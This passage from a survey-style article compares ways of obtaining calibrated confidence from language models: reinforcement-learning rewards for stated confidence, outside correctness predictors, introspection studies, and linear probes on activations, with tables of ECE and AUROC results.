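H is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and rises as their meanings diverge. Platt scaling on labelled questions turns H into a probability of error, u*. The model then learns to state a probability of error u, with the reward 1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|), so any value within 0.05 of the target earns the maximum reward. Absolute error is safe to use here because the target is already a probability. With right-or-wrong labels, a model with a 70% chance of error would minimise its expected absolute error by stating 100%.

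| Method | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 34.2% | 0.662 | 22.3% | 0.622 |
| Squared-error reward | 15.7% | 0.834 | 33.3% | 0.669 |
| Entropy-based targets | 7.2% | 0.815 | 3.2% | 0.667 |

The two trained versions ranked GSM8K answers equally well, so the difference in calibration comes entirely from their level of confidence. The new targets vary smoothly and don't fall to zero confidence when the model gets an easy question wrong, which may have kept its stated confidence moderate. But the study covers only one model and one new test set, and an ECE of 3.2% could partly reflect a lucky match between the confidence level the model learned and its accuracy on GSM8K.

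The study also did not test RLCR itself. Its squared-error version kept the answers fixed and rewarded only confidence, which is close to the variant that also transferred poorly for Damani and colleagues, with an average ECE of 25% on new datasets. After training on HotpotQA, the full RLCR model had an ECE of 20% on GSM8K, which is better than 33% but far from 3%.

### Starting confidence habits

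Some of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from the numbers that models already tended to state before training. Wang and colleagues, who designed CalibSFT to widen the range of those numbers, worked out the cost of a narrow start. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the confidence value cᵢ, uᵢ the average reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to the model's internal score ηᵢ for that value is

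∂J / ∂ηᵢ = πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

If a model writes "95%" in 98 of 100 responses and "40%" in one, the push towards 40% is multiplied by 0.01, even when 40% is the right number. The push away from 95% is also small, because J is nearly equal to the reward for 95%, which makes the term in brackets close to zero.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, because the model shifted between a few common confidence values without learning to assign higher ones to answers that were more likely to be correct. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

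This would also explain the weak result when Damani and colleagues trained only the confidence of a model that began by stating 100% every time. The model mostly learned to state a different constant confidence, so its ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08 but its AUROC reached only 0.53.

CalibSFT produced large gains on new subjects. Without it, models trained on mathematics with the five reinforcement learning methods had average ECEs of 0.240 to 0.480 across eight sets of factual and general reasoning questions. With it, the range was 0.173 to 0.189. RLCR's ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182, and its AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.713. In this comparison, the choice of method mattered much less when the model already stated a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning, so a poor result for one reward on one model is weak evidence against that reward.

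CalibSFT without reinforcement learning did not transfer as well. On the new sets, it cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, even though AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.719 to 0.799. The supervised stage brought stated confidence closer to accuracy on new subjects, but ranking answers there better by confidence required the reinforcement learning stage.

### Rewards that lean towards doubt

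Rewards that are maximized by stating the true probability can still differ in how they penalize small errors. RLCR penalizes overstating and understating confidence by a given amount equally. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Stating the true probability is still optimal, but for the same answer, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. A model that cannot find the exact probability will therefore tend to understate its confidence.

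They built a series of such rewards and found that models trained with the more cautious ones were generally less overconfident. Caution also lowered accuracy on the easy problems in DeepMath-103K, from 53.1% with the correctness reward to 33.1% with the reward just described, although in theory that reward never favours a wrong answer. All of these tests used the same kinds of questions as the training, so they do not show how a distribution shift would affect the bias.

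Lee and Lee (2026) tested a distribution shift in *RL-ARC*. Their model outputs one confidence for its reasoning, r, and another for its answer, q. The reward is RLCR's minus a further penalty, proportional to (q − r)² when the answer is right and to r² when it is wrong. The aim is to allow high confidence in an answer only when the reasoning also deserves it.

After mathematics training with RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B had an average ECE of 0.16 on six new datasets, compared with 0.20 for RLCR and 0.24 for an outside predictor. AUROC was 0.54 for both RL-ARC and RLCR, so RL-ARC improved the overall level of confidence but not how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.17 against 0.22) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.69 against 0.66). On mathematics itself, the outside predictor ranked Qwen2.5-7B's answers much better than RL-ARC did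 (0.72 against 0.60).

The extra penalty changes the best number to state. If both multiples equal k and the model chooses r to its own advantage, the average reward is highest at

q = p / (1 + k·p(1 − p))

This is below p whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct is about 63%. RL-ARC's reward therefore favours understatement, which lowers ECE wherever a shift leaves the model overconfident. It would worsen calibration on a dataset like CommonsenseQA, where the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA was 91% accurate and already underconfident.

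## The case that an outside predictor does as well

Training a model to judge its own answers makes most sense if the model has information about them that an outside observer cannot get. If it doesn't, a hospital could train one separate predictor on graded answers from several models and use it for all of them, including models whose weights it cannot access. The reinforcement learning studies used separate predictors only as baselines, each trained on one model's answers. Researchers who have built stronger predictors argue that predicting correctness is a skill learned from records of past answers, and that it matters little which model produced them.

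### Predicting one's own answers and another model's

In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first posted in 2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues tested how well Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B could predict their own correctness and each other's. Both models answered MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with the answer key marked the responses. The researchers then trained each model on about 10,000 marked responses from each target model, and used the probability it gave to the word "yes" as its prediction. One version received only the question, while another also received the response.

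| Target | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Given only the question, Llama predicted whether its own answer would be correct with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted whether Llama's answer would be correct with 78.2% accuracy. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU correctly, so a predictor that expected every answer to be right would do as well. AUROC is a better measure, and it also shows no advantage for Llama in predicting itself. When the predictors could read the responses, Qwen was better at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it recognize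 a wrong answer from any source.

Subtracting each predictor's general skill from the results in the table gives a finer test. When the predictors see only the question, Qwen beats Llama by 0.031 when the target is Qwen but by only 0.006 when the target is Llama. Self-knowledge would produce such a difference, and splitting it equally between the two models gives each an advantage of about 0.01 on its own answers. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives 0.009 and 0.005. When the predictors also see the responses, the sign reverses. Sampling error in a test of about 3,500 questions is roughly as large as these differences, so the results are consistent with a little privileged knowledge but not with much.

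Untrained models also showed no advantage in judging their own answers. Xiao and colleagues asked five small untrained models to judge one another's answers, and Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five. Gemma3-4B judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.587, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.822 on the same answers. A model can even be at a disadvantage when judging its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers they had given than in answers attributed to the user, whether or not the answers were correct. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60% when it was the model's own.

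### One predictor for eight models

A predictor that needs no special access to its target can learn from many models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a "generalized correctness model" on the combined records of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and included the name of the answering model in each example. On MMLU, it ranked the answers of all eight models better than predictors of the same size that had each trained on one model's record, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825. Qwen3-8B was itself one of the eight, and the pooled predictor reached an AUROC of 0.867 on its answers, compared with 0.835 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record.

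The pooled predictor was trained on eight times as many examples as each of the predictors it was compared with. But it still scored higher than a predictor trained for longer on one record. For Llama3.1-8B, a single-record predictor trained until it began to overfit reached 0.894, and the pooled predictor reached 0.912 under the same stopping rule.

To find out what the predictor relied on, the researchers removed parts of its input. For Llama3.1-8B, the predictor's AUROC was 0.781 with only the question, 0.852 with the chosen option letter as well, and 0.890 with the full response. The letter lets the predictor use its own knowledge of the subject to judge the answer, and the full response adds clues from the wording and explanation. Removing the target's name from the version with the option letter lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of the predictor's skill therefore comes from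 judging the answer rather than from having learned what a particular model tends to get wrong, which makes the predictor less useful on subjects where it lacks knowledge.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the predictor on selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. With Llama3-70B as the target and an error rate of 5% among the answers given, the pooled predictor allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's own P(True) and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on Llama's record alone. The second comparison is more informative, because Llama's P(True) was untrained and ranked its answers poorly (AUROC 0.584). Both training and testing used MMLU questions, so the result doesn't show how much coverage the predictor would allow if the subject matter changed.

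### New models and new questions

The pooled predictor transferred well to new models but less well to new questions. In the table, the single-record predictor was trained on the target model's answers to the same set of questions as the test, while the pooled predictor was trained only on the original eight models' answers to MMLU.

| Test | Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, Phi-3-mini, on MMLU | Target's own P(True) | 0.042 | 0.643 |
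| | Single-record predictor | 0.026 | 0.853 |
| | Pooled predictor | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| New model, Qwen3-32B, on MMLU | Target's own P(True) | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| | Single-record predictor | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| | Pooled predictor | 0.029 | 0.877 |
| New questions, TriviaQA | Target's own P(True) | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| | Single-record predictor | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| | Pooled predictor | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| | Pooled predictor after spline calibration | 0.031 | 0.896 |

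On TriviaQA, the pooled predictor ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its confidence was off by about ten points on average. Spline calibration on 5% of the target data, or roughly 700 graded answers, brought its ECE down to 0.031. The best result under this shift therefore combined an outside predictor with post-hoc calibration, which required labels from the new set of questions. Training on both sets raised AUROC on each, though for Llama3.1-8B it gave a higher ECE on TriviaQA (0.046) than training on TriviaQA alone (0.029).

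The low ECE on new models may also depend on how similar they are to the models used in training. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained an 8-billion-parameter predictor on answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks of text and images. On new questions answered by the same seven models, it reached an AUROC of 0.863, against 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. On thirteen models it was not trained on, its AUROC averaged 0.814. But on four of these, all open models such as Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, its ECE was between 0.213 and 0.296, about ten times what Xiao and colleagues found for new models. This is probably because the four models are much weaker than most of those in the training data, so the predictor expected too many right answers. Platt scaling on 100 graded answers per model cut the ECE to between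 0.066 and 0.081, and isotonic regression cut it to between 0.052 and 0.062.

The choice of training models affected the ranking too. When Hayes and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers from the four strongest models, AUROC on eleven unseen models averaged 0.649. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding two more of the less capable models raised it to 0.814. Answers from a few strong models contain too few kinds of mistake to prepare a predictor for other models.

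Two details weaken the predictor's advantage over stated confidence. First, the frontier models were only prompted to state their confidence, and after Platt scaling those numbers had an ECE of 0.034, lower than the predictor's 0.107. The predictor was still far more useful for finding errors and had a better Brier score (0.164 against 0.232). Second, the predictor received the names of the benchmark and the answering model, which raised its AUROC from 0.813 to 0.863. Some of its skill therefore came from learning which benchmarks are hard and which models are strong, and a question from a user such as a pharmacist has no benchmark name.

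### A shared sense of difficulty

A predictor trained on some models can work on others only if the models' mistakes have something in common. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for a common element in models' confidence. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The models replied only yes or no.

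Such replies are hard to compare because some models answer yes far more often than others. If one model answers yes to 80 of 100 questions and another to 40, they disagree on at least 40 questions. But if the 40 are all among the 80, the two models may rank the questions identically and differ only in their cutoffs. Moran and Whiting therefore assumed that each model has a hidden difficulty score for every question and answers yes when the score is below its own cutoff. The tetrachoric correlation estimates how similar two models' hidden scores are, whatever their cutoffs, from how often both answer yes, both answer no, or they disagree. Factor analysis then estimates how many separate scales are needed to account for the correlations among all 20 models.

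On SQuAD, a set of factual questions used here without their Wikipedia passages, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the next scale accounted for far less. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and on a set of legal questions. On factual questions, then, models largely agree on which ones are hard and differ mainly in how readily they say yes.

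This shared sense predicts success mostly on questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. Moran and Whiting built a second scale from the models' actual results on SQuAD, and questions' positions on it correlated at 0.591 with their positions on the confidence scale. The correlation fell to 0.230 when they kept only questions where between 10% and 90% of the models succeeded and between 10% and 90% were confident.

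They also tested whether a model that says it can answer a question does better on it than a model that says it can't. On SQuAD the rank correlation was only 0.037, where 1 is perfect, and it vanished among models of similar accuracy. In mathematics the correlation persisted among equally accurate models, but it came mainly from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering, so their yes or no reflected the result of an attempt.

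The average reply across all the models usually predicted one model's success better than that model's own replies did, even when the researchers sampled the model 20 times. This was true in six of seven model-benchmark pairs, and the seventh was nearly a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the average had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for the model's own replies.

All of these models were only prompted, so the study is weak evidence about trained self-reports, but it helps explain why one model's record is so useful for predicting another's.

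### Questions on which models disagree

Private knowledge can also be hidden when models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, so their correctness matches on 80. An observer who knows only whether the second model was right can rank the first model's answers with an AUROC of 0.69. If the second model's activations predict when it is likely to be right, they will also predict the first model's success, and the first model's activations will seem to contain no private knowledge.

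Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found this much agreement in practice among three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly, using either the target's own activations as it read the question or a different model's activations for the same question. On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage, in line with the results of Xiao and colleagues.

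The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes, because a probe trained on such questions could learn to reverse the other model's result. On these disagreements, the target's own activations predicted its correctness better for all three models on all three factual sets, but had no advantage on the two mathematics sets. This fits the explanation that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model learned, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem. The advantage on facts was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it arises while the model retrieves the fact.

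Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, meaning it closed 5% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, the statistically significant gaps on factual questions were between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The largest gap, 0.034 for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, closed 6.8% of the distance, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own, both close to chance. At the best single layer the gap grew to 0.081, but the probe was still weak.

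Testing only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Normally, if another model's activations suggest that it will answer a factual question correctly, the target will probably answer correctly too, but on these questions the opposite is true. The gap is therefore good evidence that a model's activations contain something specific to that model, but it overstates what an overseer would gain from them on ordinary questions. Even for facts, much of the signal comes from words in the question, which an outside predictor can also see. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes on the target's activations kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets.

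### What counts as introspection

Researchers also disagree about whether models can introspect at all. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it, a comparison Kadavath and colleagues had already made for correctness. They define a model as introspecting if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data, does not. They trained models to predict small properties of their own output, such as its second character or whether a number would be even. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability cannot explain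 both results.

The advantage disappeared on the more useful task of predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from the user. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Training on self-prediction also didn't improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues themselves point out that correctness differs from these properties because it also depends on the world. A model that can work out its likely answer internally has all it needs to report the answer's second character. But it could have excellent access to what it is about to say and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

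A model can also appear to have an advantage in predicting itself without introspecting, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of them nearly identical. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which word was a better continuation, and compared its replies with the probabilities that it and other models assigned to the same text. After accounting for similarity between models, they found that a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. These models had no training in self-prediction, so the result does not contradict Binder and colleagues' gains from training.

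Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The self-report must be more reliable than any process that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. For example, a model might write a strange sentence and infer that its sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, must be high. This does not count, because anyone who read the sentence could infer the same. In their tests, models judged their own temperature no better than chance and no better than they judged other models' temperatures. The limit on computation is useful for studying confidence because an outsider can learn how consistent a model's answers are by asking the same question twenty times, whereas a model that reported its consistency in a single run would provide information that the outsider needs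 more computation to get.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add the condition that the report must come from a representation of the model's own internal states, not merely from a computation that uses them. They also found that two well-known tests fall short of showing introspection. In one, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well, so success does not establish privileged access. The other test does require privileged access, because models had to detect when someone had altered their activations. But four open models often reported an alteration when only the prompt was unusual, which suggests that they noticed something odd without monitoring their own states. The added condition is not essential for calibration, because the pharmacist needs a number that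 contains information about the answer, whether or not the model represents its own states to produce it.

Recent results are mixed on whether models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier models tasks such as predicting a particular word of their next response or their choice in an ethical dilemma. Without special training, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found a self-prediction advantage for one pair of models on one task but no consistent pattern, and the predicting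 model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) comes closest to the argument about past records. It gave models a history of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict their behaviour in new tests. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same histories as a third party, reached 0.28. The models also predicted no better from their own history than from another model's.

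### What transfers in each case

If correctness depends mostly on how hard a question is for models in general, an outside predictor has a practical advantage when the model is replaced. A hospital that switches models could keep its predictor and reset the confidence level using perhaps a hundred graded answers from the new model. A self-report is trained into one model, so the developer would have to repeat the training on the new one.

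A shared signal misses mistakes that only one model makes. In the example of two models that agree on 80 of 100 questions, half of the first model's 20 errors are on questions that the second gets right. A predictor based only on which questions are hard for models in general would give those ten answers high confidence. Letting the predictor read the response helps. On 397 questions that some of the training models got right and others got wrong, the predictor built by Hayes and colleagues still tended to rank the right responses above the wrong ones. But such a predictor relies on clues in the response or on what it has learned about the subject. If the pharmacist's model has learned something false about one rare drug and states it fluently, a predictor with no information about the drug has little basis for giving the answer low confidence.

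Privileged knowledge would be most valuable for this kind of error, and the results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a little of it exists for facts. But it would help the pharmacist only if a model trained on other subjects could still use it. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their probability of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, then tested them on topics held out from training. To find out what the models had learned, they compared the predictions with each model's true accuracy and with its consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong.

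On arithmetic, where the held-out topics were close to the training topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the topics were further apart, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. Predictions began to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets, while their ability to track accuracy came later and did not extend far beyond the training questions.

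Consistency is specific to the model, so a self-report based on it can differ from the consensus of other models. It is a good guide when the model's answers vary. But on many of the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option, and it predicted high accuracy when its true accuracy was close to zero. If the model gives the false fact about the rare drug every time, a self-report based on consistency would express as much confidence as the outside predictor.

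## The case for reading confidence from internal activations

A self-report can also go wrong at the last step, when the model turns what it has computed about an answer into a number. Advocates of probes hold that most of the error arises here. Cacioli calls this a readout failure, meaning that the activations contain a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, but the stated number does not reflect it. On this view, a developer should ignore the stated number and read the activations directly. The pharmacist's hospital could do so only if it ran the model itself, or if the developer supplied the probe's score with each answer.

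### Training a probe

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and record its activations at one layer and one position in the text. Each recording is a list h of several thousand numbers. They then fit

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function from Platt scaling. They choose w and b to minimize the same loss as in Platt scaling, usually with a penalty on large weights. The model itself doesn't change. For a new question, the probe takes h from the same place and computes one weighted sum, which adds almost nothing to the cost of the answer.

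A linear probe is in effect Platt scaling with thousands of inputs instead of one. It can use information that the final score lacks, but it has thousands of constants fitted to the source data.

Researchers also have to choose the layer and position. A careful way to do this, described in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), is to train a probe for every combination, pick the best one on validation questions, and test only that one, once. Researchers can also compare the probe with an obvious shortcut, such as prompt length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests before the model had written any of it, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the link between prompt length and task difficulty doesn't fully explain the probe's performance.

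### A model trained to forecast the news

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe on the activations of Eternis-Forecaster 8B with the model's stated confidence. The model is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. It receives a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, often with several news articles, and reasons before giving an answer and a probability. The researchers tried probes at all 36 layers and chose one at layer 21 that uses how the activations vary together across the text.

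| Test questions | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence on all three sets of questions, but its advantage shrank on the new sources. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was less than half that of stated confidence on familiar questions, 28% lower on Sky Sports and 21% lower on Al Jazeera. The probe's ECE on Al Jazeera was three times its ECE on familiar questions.

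On familiar questions, the probe and stated confidence ranked answers equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe improved only calibration. A post-hoc correction might have matched that improvement. Stated confidence was nearly right below 0.5 and too high above it, and answers marked 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. Isotonic regression can correct this kind of error, but it cannot reorder answers, so it could not have repaired stated confidence on Al Jazeera questions, where the AUROC fell to 0.587.

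It is unclear whether the forecaster's stated probability was a trained self-report. Sarfati and colleagues describe the forecaster's training as in the style of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which often scores only correctness, but they do not give the reward. However, the prompt lists a score of −(1 − p)² for a right answer given with probability p and −1 − p² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward minus 1. If training used this score, the probe beat a trained self-report on both new sources.

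Results for two GLM models, which had no such forecasting training, are consistent with this. Their stated confidence had ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255, about three times the forecaster's, while their probes had ECEs of 0.054 and 0.102. The gap between stated and internal confidence was much smaller in the trained forecaster, though the models and the news articles also differed.

In a second experiment, the researchers did train stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with DCPO, a reinforcement learning method that optimizes reasoning and confidence separately. They then fitted probes on MATH, a standard set of problems, and tested them on 145 problems from other competitions, with four responses to each.

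| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other signal | ECE, probe | ECE, best other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DCPO | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| After DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

After DCPO trained the self-report, stated confidence with an isotonic correction had the lowest ECE, and the probe lost its advantage in calibration. The probe still ranked answers better than any other signal, but its lead had shrunk by more than half.

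### Two directions in activation space

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar studied models that were only prompted for their confidence. They found that the direction for accuracy and the direction for stated confidence were almost at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, an activation's position along the accuracy direction had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's success rate over repeated attempts, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

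They then tested whether the second direction controls the stated number. They asked each question under 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, and subtracted the average activations for low-confidence replies from those for high-confidence replies. Averaging these differences over many questions gave a vector v. Because each difference compares replies to the same question, the question's difficulty largely cancels out. To steer the model, they changed its activations while it was writing:

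h′ = h + α · v

Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics questions was 23%, 65% and 99% with α at −0.75, 0 and 0.75. A vector built only from mathematics also raised Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence on trivia, from 24% to 77% at α = 0.75. In the same test, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence rose only from 59% to 64%.

Steering by a fixed amount raises or lowers the stated confidence of every answer, which does not by itself improve calibration. Miao and Ungar therefore used a probe to estimate accuracy, then steered the stated confidence towards that estimate in a separate run. This improved calibration four- to sevenfold. The separate run mattered because steering a model while it was solving the problem lowered its accuracy.

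The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give similar scores. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of the two scores is w₁ᵀΣw₂, which can be large even when w₁ᵀw₂ is zero.

The angle also depended on the prompt and on how the researchers measured it. When they used differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine similarity reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 if it solved the problem and rated its confidence together. The steering result is stronger evidence, because it shows that the stated confidence can change a lot while the question stays the same. But it comes from models prompted to state their confidence, so it is weak evidence about models trained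 to do so.

### Stated confidence on degraded photographs

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested how confidence changes when the input gets worse. The internal signal was the average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no probe. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text, had to choose which of four dishes appeared in each of 100 food photographs. Ferdous repeated the test with six kinds of damage to the photographs, such as blur, glare and darkness, at three strengths each.

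Stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On the darkest images, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about what guessing would give, but stated confidence still averaged 0.87. Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99 in the other conditions that had errors. On the darkest images, its AUROC was 0.62, close to chance, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.75. Average token probability fell by only 0.06 there while accuracy fell by 0.77, so neither signal was a usable warning of the drop in accuracy.

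Most of these AUROC values rest on only a few errors. On the clean images, 99 of 100 answers were right, so an AUROC of 0.92 means only that the one wrong answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the right ones. Strong glare is a better test because it caused about 13 errors. Under strong glare, the AUROC was 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence.

The stated numbers also came from prompting rather than training. Ferdous used one prompt, whose worked example had a confidence of 85, so the numbers may be constant partly because the model copied the example. A second model, SmolVLM, produced a readable number in only one of fifteen attempts.

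Ferdous also applied temperature scaling to the stated confidence. On clean images the model was right 99% of the time but stated about 0.9, so the fitted temperature was 0.50, which sharpens the confidence, turning 0.9 into 0.99. This cut ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002. The same temperature lowered ECE in 14 of the 19 conditions. On the darkest images, it turned 0.87 into about 0.98 and raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. ECE also rose in four other conditions, all with an accuracy of 0.93 or lower.

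Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant number cannot add information. But the correction did extra harm on the darkest images because it raised confidence that was already too high, as it had for the newer image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested.

### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Probes are also fitted to source data, and they can fail in the same way as a temperature. In the experiments on CoCA, a probe trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.71 on programming. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to find out how common this is. They measured how well the probes ranked answers with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the least trusted answers first removes the worst ones first, and 0 if the order is no better than random. The table gives their results on short-answer questions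 for one of the most robust designs, a small neural network that uses middle-layer activations.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
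| No training (probability of the whole answer) | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The probability of the whole answer needs no source data, and it beat this probe in every shifted setting. Only one of the study's eleven trained methods did better than the answer's probability after any shift, scoring 0.59 against 0.57. On long answers, such as summaries, the answer's probability was useless and the shifted probes were close to useless.

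Probes trained directly on the new data still worked, so the activations still contained the information. But the relation between activations and correctness had changed.

Testing only on familiar data would have given little warning of how the probes performed after a shift. Averaged over both models on a smaller set of tests, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 on familiar data and last-layer probes scored 0.52. After a shift, the averages were 0.27 and 0.06. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma-3-12B, where features taken from activations lost much of their lead on new tasks and several features based on token probabilities held up better.

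Probes do much better when the task stays similar. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a frozen probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence in all six models tested when only the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material changed. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions, using activations from before the model wrote anything. The probes carried over to other sets of factual questions and beat stated confidence there, although *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that they had more trouble with mathematical reasoning.

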